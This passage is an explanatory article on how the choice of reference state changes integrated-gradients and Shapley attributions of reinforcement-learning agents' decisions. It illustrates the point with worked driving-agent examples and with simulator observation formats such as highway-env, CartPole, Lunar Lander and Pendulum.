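# Choosing a neutral reference state when attributing an agent's decisions to its observations

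## What is a reference state, and why does attribution need one?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs, giving each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers and later applied them to agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose an action. Path-based attribution compares the agent's outputs at two states, the one it observed and one the user picks, and splits the difference among the observed features. The state the user picks is the reference state, which many papers call the "baseline".

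For images, the usual reference state is a black picture. An agent that observes positions, speeds or the squares of a board has no obvious equivalent. The choice matters because different references can lead to qualitatively different explanations, as *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a newer path method, points out.

### What the agent observes

An agent's policy is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Many agents receive no pixels at all. They work from a structured observation, a record of named quantities that each have their own meaning and unit. The driving simulator highway-env produces such records, and Farama's *Observations*, a page of its documentation, contains a small one. The agent's own car moves at 15 metres per second. One car follows 15 metres behind in the same lane at 12 metres per second, and another drives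 8 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side at 13.5. Before the agent receives these numbers, the simulator divides positions by 100 and speeds by 20, and it can express the other cars relative to the agent's own. With the simulator's presence flag and one unused row added, the record looks like this:

| | Presence | Position along road | Position across road | Speed along road | Speed across road |
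|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own car | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Car behind | 1 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Car ahead | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Unused row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table has a fixed number of rows. When there are too few cars to fill them, the simulator writes zeros in the rest, and only the presence flag distinguishes an unused row from a car at zero offset. So the meaning of a zero depends on the column. In any row other than the agent's own, a zero position along the road means the car is level with the agent, a zero speed means it is keeping pace with the agent, and a zero presence flag means there is no car.

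### The number to explain

Attribution divides up a single number, the explained output, and for an agent there are several candidates. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes. (Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what its actions bring about.) For behaviour, the natural choice is the probability of the action the agent took. An agent that steers or applies torque chooses from a continuous range, where any exact action has probability zero, so they instead use the mean of the distribution from which the agent draws its action. For outcomes, they use the expected return, which is the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onward. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the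 agent or an outside observer.

Their example of a self-driving car shows how much these can differ. At a junction, a road sign has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. The car follows the arrow, and would turn at random if it could not see the arrow. The arrow therefore raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so it gets all 0.5 of the credit and the distance gets none. But both roads are equally long, and the expected return is 8 whichever way the car turns. If we explain the expected return instead, the arrow gets no credit either. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), warns that attributing a value function, the estimate of future reward that many agents learn, explains it as a predictor and tells us little about why the agent acted as it did.

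An attribution of behaviour can explain either an action's raw score or its probability. Most policies with a fixed list of actions compute a raw score for each action, then convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one, a step known as softmax. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which can distort the credit each feature gets. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a two-feature example in which the score is x₁ + x₂ and both reference values are zero. At x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is practically 1, up from 0.5 at the reference, and x₁ gets credit for the whole 0.5 increase. At x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 100, the probability is still practically 1, but the two features split the credit, so x₁ gets only 0.25 even though its contribution to the score has doubled.

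Some prefer to attribute an action's score because its probability flattens near 0 and 1, but two networks can behave identically and still give the chosen action different scores, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes how equally well trained networks can end up with radically different attributions this way, and favours probabilities. The difference between two scores avoids both problems, because anything added to both cancels out and the difference does not flatten. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this difference to explain why an image classifier scores one class above another. For a chess program, *Explain Your Move* (2019) similarly argues that a feature should count as important only if it affects the chosen move relative to the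 alternatives. When an agent picks from a list of actions, a difference of scores is probably the best default.

Users need to choose which output to explain before they look for a reference state, because the same state can look neutral for one output and extreme for another. For example, an agent may steer straight ahead in a state where its braking output is very high.

### Integrated gradients

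The standard path-based method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. Write f for the explained output, x for the observed state and x′ for the reference state. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) describes a point on the straight line from the reference state (α = 0) to the observed state (α = 1). The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only feature i changes slightly, and the integral averages that rate along the line. The attribution is this average multiplied by the factor in front, which is the change in feature i from the reference state to the observed state.

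Computing the gradient at the observed state takes much less computation than integrating gradients along a path from a reference state, but it can miss a feature the network depends on heavily, because the network's output can be flat at that point. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that x does not matter. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 includes the slope between 0 and 1 and gives x an attribution of 1.

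In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the attributions within 5 percent of f(x) − f(x′), the output at the observed state minus the output at the reference state. The exact attributions add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

The proof is short, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it out. Let g(α) be the output at the point α along the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the gradients, each times the distance its feature travels:

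g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IGᵢ.

Completeness holds for every reference state, however odd, so a correct sum shows only that the arithmetic is accurate. The method also explains only the difference between the outputs at the observed and reference states. If an agent brakes with probability 0.9 at the observed state and 0.7 at the reference state, the attributions divide up the 0.2 difference and leave the other 0.7 unexplained. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, complain that researchers routinely overlook this and read the result as an account of the whole output.

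Any other smooth path between the same two states gives the same total but can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

### The simplest model already needs a reference

One might hope that the reference only matters for complicated networks. It matters for a weighted sum. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … plus a constant, the gradient for feature i is the weight wᵢ everywhere, the integral does nothing, and

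IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

A hypothetical driving agent observes its speed in metres per second and the gap to the car in front in metres. Its preference for braking over keeping speed is 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × gap. At 15 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres, the preference is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2, so the agent brakes.

With zero speed and zero gap as the reference state, speed gets +3.0 and the gap gets −0.8. The gap counts against braking because 8 metres is more room than the reference gap of zero. If the reference state instead has the observed speed and a gap of 50 metres, speed gets 0 and the gap gets −0.1 × (8 − 50) = +4.2. The gap is now the only feature that counts in favour of braking. The model, the state and the decision are the same in both cases, and both sets of numbers satisfy completeness.

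Speed got zero attribution in that second comparison even though its weight is 0.2. This happens in every model, however complicated, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero whenever a feature equals its reference value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but an all-zero reference would give it no importance. Similarly, a black reference image gives black pixels zero attribution, even if they make up the object in the picture. A zero attribution can therefore mean either that the policy ignores the feature or that the feature has the same value in both states.

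### Shapley values with one reference state

Much of the evidence on agents comes from a related method, so it helps to know how far its results transfer. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output when features switch from absent to present in every possible order. The definition leaves open what "absent" means. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a version that borrows the missing values from a single reference state. With two features, the credit for x₁ is

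½ [f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂)] + ½ [f(x₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of switching x₁ while x₂ still has its reference value, and the second is the effect of switching x₁ after x₂ has been switched. Each feature jumps directly from one value to the other. If we picture the two states as opposite corners of a box, integrated gradients follows the diagonal, while Shapley values average over the routes along the edges. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by splitting each feature's change into many small steps and treating each step as a separate feature. As the steps shrink, the Shapley values of a smooth function approach integrated gradients.

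With both Shapley values and integrated gradients, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), and a feature that equals its reference value gets zero attribution. The two methods give identical attributions for any function that adds up separate terms for each feature, such as a weighted sum, since the path then makes no difference, as *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows that the methods also agree on products of different features. Sarpong and Commey work through x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), where both features get ½ from a reference of (0, 0), but x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1 from a reference of (1, 0). If a Shapley study of an agent finds that its explanation changes with the reference, we should expect integrated gradients to be similarly sensitive.

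The exact split does not carry over from Shapley values to integrated gradients. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a zero reference. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the path from the reference to the input, while Shapley values give ½ to each. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), the gap is proportionally smaller: integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, and Shapley values give 170 and 46. Rankings and signs from a Shapley study are therefore at most suggestive for a path method when features interact strongly.

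The two methods also query the policy on different inputs. This matters when those inputs are off-distribution states, which the agent rarely or never met in training, so training did not constrain its output there. Shapley values use mixtures, such as one car's position with another car's speed. A straight path uses in-between values, such as a presence flag of 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the mixtures less realistic for images, and a dimmed photograph does look more natural than one with half its pixels blacked out. I would not assume that mixtures are also less realistic for structured observations.

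 A chessboard without one of its bishops is usually still a possible position, while a board with half a bishop is not.

Some studies of agents use another version, which averages over the states the agent actually meets instead of giving a missing feature a fixed value. Its results transfer least well. The journey in the road-sign example has two signs, one pointing right at 10 miles and one pointing left at 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues average over the two and give the arrow and the distance 0.25 each for the right turn, because either one is enough to tell the junctions apart. If the second sign were the single reference state and the policy read only the arrow, the arrow would get a credit of 1 and the distance 0.

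### The advice of 2017, and why a black image seemed to fit

Sundararajan and colleagues set two requirements for a reference. The output at the reference should be near zero, so that the attributions divide up f(x) itself and the reader can ignore the comparison. The reference should also convey "a complete absence of signal". They added the second requirement because the first is too easy to meet. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". If that image is the reference, the attributions could pick up artefacts of the tampering.

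A black image seemed to meet both criteria. It is a valid input, people see nothing in it, and a classifier's probability for the class in question is close to zero. For text, the paper recommended an all-zero vector, which corresponds to no actual word, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

Cui and Fan argue that the condition on the output only seemed reasonable because softmax pushes most class probabilities towards zero. When they gave an object detector a black image, it still produced boxes and class scores. They propose choosing the reference based on the input alone.

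A near-zero output is a worse sign of neutrality for an agent than for a classifier with many classes. A classifier with a thousand classes gives each class a probability of 0.001 on average, so near-zero probabilities are normal. An agent with five actions gives each action a probability of 0.2 on average, in every state. If its probability of braking is near zero, it is almost certain to do something else, which is hardly neutral. A mean steering angle of zero is also a definite decision, to drive straight on. Zero means that the agent has no preference only when the output is the difference between two action scores, and then only between those two actions.

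### Five meanings of "neutral"

For an image classifier, a black image has all-zero pixels, shows nothing, and produces an output near zero, so nobody had to say which of these properties made it a good reference. For an agent, "neutral" can mean at least five things, and the same state rarely fits them all.

A reference state can set every entry to 0. In the driving record, that includes the flag for the agent's own car, so the agent is absent from the road.

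A reference state can be a typical one, such as the average of everything the agent met in training. But averaging structured records can produce an unrealistic state. If the car ahead is in the left lane half the time and the right lane the other half, its average position straddles the line. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about weather and climate models, where the mean state may never occur. It also lists alternatives, such as the usual conditions for that day of the year or another forecast, and suggests choosing according to the aim of the explanation.

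An empty-scene reference removes the other cars but keeps the agent's own position and speed. It isn't necessarily neutral, because the agent may well strongly favor one action on an empty road, such as speeding up.

An empty road is different from a road about which the agent knows nothing. A driver may accelerate when they can see that the lane is clear, but should not in thick fog. Most policies have no input that stands for "unknown". Beechey and colleagues point out that a special placeholder value does not help unless the agent trained with it, because otherwise the agent has not learned that it means missing information. In highway-env, a row of zeros already means that there is no car.

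Finally, the agent can be indifferent between the action it took and the alternative. This is a property of the policy's output, so it can't be determined from the record alone. A state that meets this condition is an indifference reference. It may be a crowded road on which braking and keeping speed score the same. There are usually many such states.

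## How much can the reference change the explanation of one decision?

Integrated gradients can give seven different explanations of one decision by a very simple policy, all with correct arithmetic. Consider an invented driving agent that observes three numbers. The flag p is 1 if there is a car ahead and 0 if there is not, d is the gap to that car in tens of metres, and v is the agent's own speed in tens of metres per second. Its preference for braking over keeping speed is

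f = −1 + p × max(0, v − d)

and it brakes when f is above zero. The term v − d compares the distance the agent covers in one second with the gap, so the agent brakes if there is a car ahead and that distance exceeds the gap by more than 10 metres. On an empty road, p = 0 cancels the gap and the speed, and f is −1.

The decision being explained occurs at (p, d, v) = (1, 1, 3). A car is 10 metres ahead and the agent is travelling at 30 metres per second, so f = −1 + 2 = 1 and the agent brakes. Because the policy is invented, the numbers below can only show which effects are possible. Later sections cover which of these effects appear in trained agents.

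### Seven references for one decision

As long as v is greater than d, the gradients are

∂f/∂p = v − d, ∂f/∂d = −p, ∂f/∂v = p

If d is greater than v, the car is too far away to matter and all three gradients are zero.

**All-zero.** The straight line from (0, 0, 0) passes through the points (α, α, 3α), where v − d = 2α. The attributions are

- p: 1 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 1
- d: 1 × ∫₀¹ (−α) dα = −0.5
- v: 3 × ∫₀¹ α dα = 1.5

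They sum to 2, because f rises from −1 to 1.

**Empty road.** This reference keeps the agent's speed at 3 and sets p to 0. The gap has no natural value when there is no car, but the record needs some number there. If the designer writes 0, the reference is (0, 0, 3) and v − d = 3 − α along the line:

- p: 1 × ∫₀¹ (3 − α) dα = 2.5
- d: 1 × ∫₀¹ (−α) dα = −0.5

A designer could equally write the sensor's maximum range, say 100 metres, since there is nothing closer than that. The reference is then (0, 10, 3), and v − d = 9α − 7, which is negative until α = 7/9. Only the rest of the line contributes:

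- p: 1 × ∫ (9α − 7) dα from 7/9 to 1 = 2/9, or about 0.22
- d: −9 × ∫ (−α) dα from 7/9 to 1 = 16/9, or about 1.78

Speed gets zero in both cases because it does not change.

**Averages.** Suppose the agent's log contains two states, an empty road at 30 metres per second, (0, 0, 3), and a car 40 metres ahead at 20 metres per second, (1, 4, 2). One option is to average the states and use the mean, (0.5, 2, 2.5), as the reference. Along that line p = 0.5 + 0.5α and v − d = 0.5 + 1.5α:

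- p: 0.5 × ∫₀¹ (0.5 + 1.5α) dα = 0.625
- d: −1 × ∫₀¹ −(0.5 + 0.5α) dα = 0.75
- v: 0.5 × ∫₀¹ (0.5 + 0.5α) dα = 0.375

The other option is to compute attributions with each logged state as the reference and then average them. The empty road gives 2.5, −0.5 and 0, as before. From (1, 4, 2), the gradients are zero along the first half of the line, and the attributions are 0, 1.5 and 0.5. The averages are 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

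Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network prefers neither option. With a car present, this agent is indifferent whenever v − d = 1. Two such states are (1, 2, 3), where the gap is 20 metres, and (1, 1, 2), where the agent is driving at 20 metres per second. Each differs from the observed state in only one feature, so all the credit goes to the gap with the first reference and to the speed with the second.

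| Reference | (p, d, v) | Total explained | Car present (p) | Gap (d) | Speed (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Empty road, gap written as 0 | (0, 0, 3) | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Empty road, gap written as 100 m | (0, 10, 3) | 2 | 0.22 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Mean of two logged states | (0.5, 2, 2.5) | 1.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Attributions averaged over the two logged states | (0, 0, 3) and (1, 4, 2) | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
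| Indifferent, larger gap | (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent, lower speed | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Rankings, signs and totals

Four of these references leave the same total of 2 to be explained, but each puts the features in a different order. Speed contributes most to braking with the all-zero reference. The car's presence comes first if the reference is an empty road with a gap of 0, and the gap comes first if the empty road's gap is set to 100 metres instead. Averaging the attributions over the logged states puts presence first again, but the gap now ranks above speed.

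The sign of the gap's attribution also changes. As with the weighted sum, the all-zero reference makes the gap count against braking, because a gap of zero means the cars are touching. This correctly describes f, but someone who saw only the −0.5 could easily conclude that the agent treats 10 metres at motorway speed as a safe gap.

This sign depends on how the designer recorded the distance. Suppose the record contained closeness, 10 − d, instead of the gap d. Sundararajan and Najmi show that neither integrated gradients nor single-reference Shapley values change when a feature's units or zero point change, as long as the reference changes with them. But a user who again sets every feature to zero has picked a new reference, because zero closeness means a gap of 100 metres. In the original units, that reference is (0, 10, 0). The attributions become 0.17 for presence, 1.38 for distance and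 0.46 for speed, so distance is now the main reason to brake.

With the mean state as the reference, the attributions total only 1.75, because that state contains half a car 20 metres ahead, which already raises f from −1 to −0.75. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) had a similar problem with particle-collision data in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*. Each particle's charge was +1 or −1, so their average reference had a charge near zero, which they call unphysical. Averaging the attributions instead of the states avoids starting from half a car, although the line from the empty road still passes through half a car.

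When the agent is indifferent at the reference, the attributions sum to 1, the distance from indifference to the observed preference. Many more than two references meet this condition. For any number a that keeps the gap and speed realistic, the agent is also indifferent at (1, 1 + a, 2 + a), and using that reference attributes a to the gap and 1 − a to speed. With a = 0.5, they share the credit equally. A user who requires only that the agent be indifferent at the reference can therefore still get almost any split between gap and speed.

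None of these states gives the car's presence any credit, even though the agent would never brake without a car. That may be what the user wants. For an applicant who has been refused a loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on features the applicant cannot change, such as age. The explanation then covers only what the applicant could do differently. Similarly, a reference with a car present suits someone who wants to know how much slower the agent would have to drive to stop braking, but not someone who wants to know whether the car mattered at all. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* says one advantage of explicit references is that they make it clear which question is being asked.

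The choice of reference can also have large effects outside invented formulas. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared references for four attribution methods on tabular data, which is similar in form to an agent's structured observations. It found that the choice could greatly affect the quality of the attributions, and that no reference was best in every case. The paper tested ordinary prediction models, so its results don't show how large the effect is for agents.

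### The half-present car

The two empty-road references describe the same road, and f is −1 at both, but the presence flag gets an attribution of 2.5 with one and 0.22 with the other.

When the missing gap is set to 100 metres, the gap shrinks along the straight line while the flag gradually rises to 1. The gap starts to matter only below 30 metres, which it reaches at α = 7/9. By then the flag is already at 0.78 and has only 0.22 left to rise, so it receives little credit, while the gap still has 20 metres left to shrink with the car almost fully present.

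A longer sensor range makes this worse. If the designer writes the missing gap as 10D metres, with D at least 3, the flag's credit is 2/(D − 1). Doubling the range from 100 to 200 metres cuts the credit from 0.22 to 0.11, although the policy's formula, the observed state and the decision stay the same.

Shapley values with the same single reference switch the flag and the gap in both orders and average the effects, so they never use a half-present car. If the flag changes first, a car appears 100 metres away and the output stays the same, so the gap gets the whole 2. If the gap changes first, the output stays the same until the car appears, so the flag gets the 2. The average is 1 each. Part of the disagreement between the two empty-road explanations therefore comes from the path.

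Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods, which agree on sums and simple products, can differ when a function has a kink, such as a maximum. Writing the missing gap as 0 keeps v above d throughout, so f behaves like the simple product p × (v − d) and both methods give 2.5 and −0.5. Writing it as 100 metres makes the line cross the kink at v = d.

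Shapley values can also be affected by a kink that the straight line used by integrated gradients misses. From the all-zero reference, they include a mixture in which the agent is stationary 10 metres behind a car, and the formula ignores the car in that case. The Shapley values are 1.17, −0.33 and 1.17, so presence and speed tie, whereas integrated gradients puts speed ahead.

Hama and colleagues consider three ways to handle yes-or-no features in integrated gradients. One is to let the feature take in-between values, as above. Another is to blend the model's outputs at 0 and 1, which changes nothing here because f is already a straight-line function of p. The third is to make the feature jump at some point on the path. The jump point matters a lot when the missing gap is 100 metres:

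| Route from (0, 10, 3) to (1, 1, 3) | Car present (p) | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.22 | 1.78 |
| Flag jumps halfway | 0 | 2 |
| Flag jumps at the end | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 |

Halfway along, the gap is still 55 metres, so the car's appearance has no effect. Hama and colleagues say there is no principled reason for jumping halfway, and they recommend in-between values because these are fast to compute.

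They also have some evidence that this works. They trained a network to predict house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, 36 of them yes-or-no. To compare attribution methods, they switched features between a house and a reference house in the order each method ranked them, and scored how quickly the predicted price rose or fell. For rises, integrated gradients scored 0.572, an approximation of Shapley values scored 0.628, and a random order scored about zero. For falls, the two methods were nearly tied at 0.422 and 0.423.

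Feng and colleagues' results are similarly encouraging. They fitted neural networks to data from known formulas, including ones with kinks, and found little difference between the two methods. But both teams mostly used references fairly close to the input. Hama and colleagues picked each reference house from the 20 most similar candidates, and Feng and colleagues used the midpoint of each feature's range. A missing gap written as 100 metres is much further from an observed gap of 10, and most of the line between them is flat, so neither study rules out a large distortion in that case.

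### Adding up the car's features

Adding the credit for p and d to get a single credit for the car removes the difference between the results for the two empty roads. The sum is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 when the missing gap is 0, and 0.22 + 1.78 = 2 when it is 100 metres. Every route in the second table also gives the car 2.

If the reference differs from the observed state only in one object's features, every other feature already has its reference value, so its attribution is zero. By completeness, the attributions to the object's features must then sum to f(x) − f(x′), whatever the path. Two ways of encoding the object's absence therefore give it the same total attribution if the policy's output is the same at both.

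That last condition holds here because the formula multiplies the gap by p. A trained network may not ignore the gap completely when the flag is 0. If unused rows contained only zeros during training, a row with a flag of 0 and a gap of 100 metres is off-distribution, and the network was not trained to treat it as an empty road.

The remedy also fails if anything else changes. Suppose the reference has no car and a stationary agent. If the missing gap is written as 0, this is the all-zero reference, and the car gets 0.5 and speed gets 1.5. If the gap is written as 100 metres, the car gets 1.54 and speed gets 0.46. Changing the placeholder moves about half of the total credit from speed to the car, even though f is −1 at both references. Removing two cars at once can cause the same problem, because the way their fixed combined credit is divided between them can still change.

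Grouping also has a drawback, since the sum no longer shows whether the agent responded to the car's distance or only to its presence. But the individual numbers don't reliably show this either when they depend on a placeholder. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report both the reference and how they group features. For an agent that observes lists of objects, researchers should also report the values that stand for a missing object.

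## What does an all-zero observation mean to an agent?

An all-zero reference is probably so common because it saves the user from having to choose one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists the all-zero vector as the default for integrated gradients, and Sarpong and Commey note that many implementations of gradient methods use it. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* reports that it is also common in work on tabular data. There seems to be no count of how many studies of agents use it, and some of these studies never name their reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Explainability*, an online demonstration with a spacecraft-landing agent, lets the user choose between zeros and a running average.

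A mathematical argument also supports using zero. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants called biases. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that if every bias is zero and the layers' nonlinear functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces an all-zero output. An agent built this way would give every action the same score and so have no preference. But most networks have biases, which can give an agent a standing preference for one action. The paper reports that the output is often near zero anyway, and calls the choice of zero reasonable, "although arbitrary".

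### What the zeros stand for

Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* describes an environment in Gymnasium, a standard collection of small environments for training agents. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. It observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. All zeros means a centred, stationary cart with a motionless, upright pole. This is a good reference because every episode starts with all four numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, so the agent has plenty of experience near this state. The task is also symmetric, so a well-trained agent should have little reason to prefer either push.

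An all-zero observation is a stranger reference for the agent in Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, which fires engines to bring a spacecraft down on a pad. This agent observes two coordinates, two speeds, the craft's angle and rotation speed, and a flag for each leg that is 1 when the leg touches the ground. The simulator measures the coordinates from the pad, so all zeros means the craft is at the pad, level and still, with neither leg touching the ground. In *lunar_lander.py*, the code of an older version, zero height puts the centre of the craft one leg's height above the pad, so the craft has almost landed. It starts each episode at a height of about 1.4.

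The same code computes a running score that falls as the lander's speed, tilt and distance from the pad increase. All three penalties are zero at the all-zero state, where the only possible improvement is 10 points for each leg that touches down. So if the agent fires its main engine high above the ground, using an all-zero reference means comparing that decision with what the agent would do just before a perfect landing. That comparison may be interesting, but the all-zero state doesn't represent an absence of signal, because it is nearly the best state the agent can reach.

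In Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, an all-zero observation is impossible. The agent applies torque to swing a pendulum upright, and it observes the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle, plus its angular speed. The squares of the cosine and sine always sum to 1, so the two can't both be zero. They are also the coordinates of the pendulum's free end, so setting both to zero would put the free end at the pivot. Checking each value separately would not reveal the problem, because either can be zero by itself.

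The agent never trained on this reference, so nothing constrains its output there, even though the reference is equally far from every angle and so favours none of them. If the designers had recorded the angle itself, all zeros would have meant upright and motionless, which is the goal of the task. Choosing a valid reference doesn't fully solve the problem, because the straight line from upright, (1, 0), to hanging, (−1, 0), still passes through (0, 0) halfway.

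Highway-env uses this impossible combination on purpose in one case. An agent can observe the distance to its next waypoint and the cosine and sine of the waypoint's direction. The Farama Foundation's source code returns zero for all three if the car has no destination. An agent that sometimes trained without a destination can learn what the zeros mean, but they are off-distribution for an agent that always had one.

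### Contact or nothing there

A distance of zero normally means contact. The lidar observation in highway-env divides the car's surroundings into sectors and records the distance and relative speed of the nearest object in each. The code first fills every entry with the sensor's maximum range, 60 metres by default, and overwrites an entry only when it finds something closer. All zeros would therefore mean that objects are touching the car on every side. However, an example in the Farama Foundation's documentation has an obstacle in one of eight sectors and zeros in the other seven, which suggests that zero means "nothing detected".

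The code also fills the speed column with the maximum range. An empty sector therefore looks the same as one with an object 60 metres away that is receding at 60 metres per second. A reference with nothing around the car has to use the same values, since the agent trained on them.

MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics, returns a distance of −1 when a ray hits nothing, as does the robot sensor in mujocolab's *RayCast Sensor*. Zero again means contact. If the user instead picks −1 as the reference and the robot observes an object 5 metres away, the straight path from −1 to 5 crosses zero a sixth of the way along, so the attributions include the policy's response to touching the object.

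In the occupancy grid, another highway-env format that Farama documents, zeros do mean "nothing there". The grid splits the surroundings into cells and marks each cell that contains a car with a 1. A second layer records relative speeds, so a car that matches the agent's speed gets a 0, just like an empty cell. An optional third layer marks road with 1 and everything else with 0. If that layer is on, an all-zero reference removes the road as well as the cars.

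The meaning of a zero can depend on a single setting. By default, highway-env records other cars' positions and speeds relative to the agent, but the user can make them relative to the road. Suppose the agent is at position (5, 4), travelling at 15 metres per second, and a user sets another car's position and speed to zero but leaves it marked as present. That car is stationary, 5 metres behind the agent and 4 metres to the side, if the values are relative to the road, but it is in the same place as the agent and moving with it if they are relative to the agent.

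Categories have a similar problem. A one-hot field has one entry per category, with a 1 in the entry that applies and zeros elsewhere. Highway-env can encode predicted collisions this way, with one entry per second. If the agent is travelling at 20 metres per second and a car 25 metres ahead is travelling at 15, the gap closes in 5 seconds, so the fifth entry is 1. If the agent also travels at 15, the gap never closes, and every entry is 0. All zeros is therefore a normal observation, meaning that no collision is predicted. If the field instead held the time to collision in seconds, zero would mean an immediate collision. A one-hot field for the colour of a working traffic light is never all zeros, because exactly one entry is always 1.

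### What preprocessing does to zero

Many teams standardise observations before training by subtracting each feature's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised value of zero is the feature's training mean, so two teams can both report a "zero baseline" but have used quite different reference states.

The hypothetical agent whose preference for braking is 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × gap shows how much this matters. Three teams explain its decision at 15 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres, all with the reference set to zero. The first records speed and gap directly. The second records how far the speed is above or below a limit of 25 metres per second. The third standardises both features, using training means of 20 metres per second for speed and 50 metres for gap.

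| Recording | What zero stands for | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Stationary, no gap | +3.0 | −0.8 |
| Speed relative to the limit | 25 m/s, no gap | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Both standardised | 20 m/s, gap of 50 m | −1.0 | +4.2 |

Speed is the main reason to brake in the first row and a reason not to brake in the other two. The difference comes from subtracting the mean, which changes the state that zero stands for. Dividing by the standard deviation afterwards leaves zero where it was. If the training software updates the mean as the agent learns, zero stands for a different state at each stage of training.

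Scaling a feature to run from 0 to 1 makes zero its lowest value. *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management* (Małota, Koperek and Funika, 2023) applies integrated gradients to agents that add and remove virtual machines in a simulated cloud. The agents observe seven measures scaled this way, such as processor use and the share of jobs waiting. The paper doesn't state which reference it used, but if it was zero, each decision was compared with a cloud that had no machines and no work.

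In one example from Małota and colleagues, the agent removes a large machine when many machines are running and almost no jobs are waiting. They call this appropriate for both reasons, but the attributions assign the decision to the number of machines and give the queue a small negative value. With a zero reference, a nearly empty queue could hardly have received a larger attribution, however strongly the agent responds to queues, because it is so close to its reference value. With a long queue as the reference, the short queue might have received a large attribution in favor of removing the machine.

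Low credit was not always misleading, though. Another measure, the recent waiting time, had negligible attributions in one agent. When Małota and colleagues retrained that agent without that measure, it performed about as well.

### The argument from input shifts

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this dependence on the recording into a general objection. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is its bias. Now add a constant vector m to every input and change the bias to b − w·m. The neuron computes

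w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

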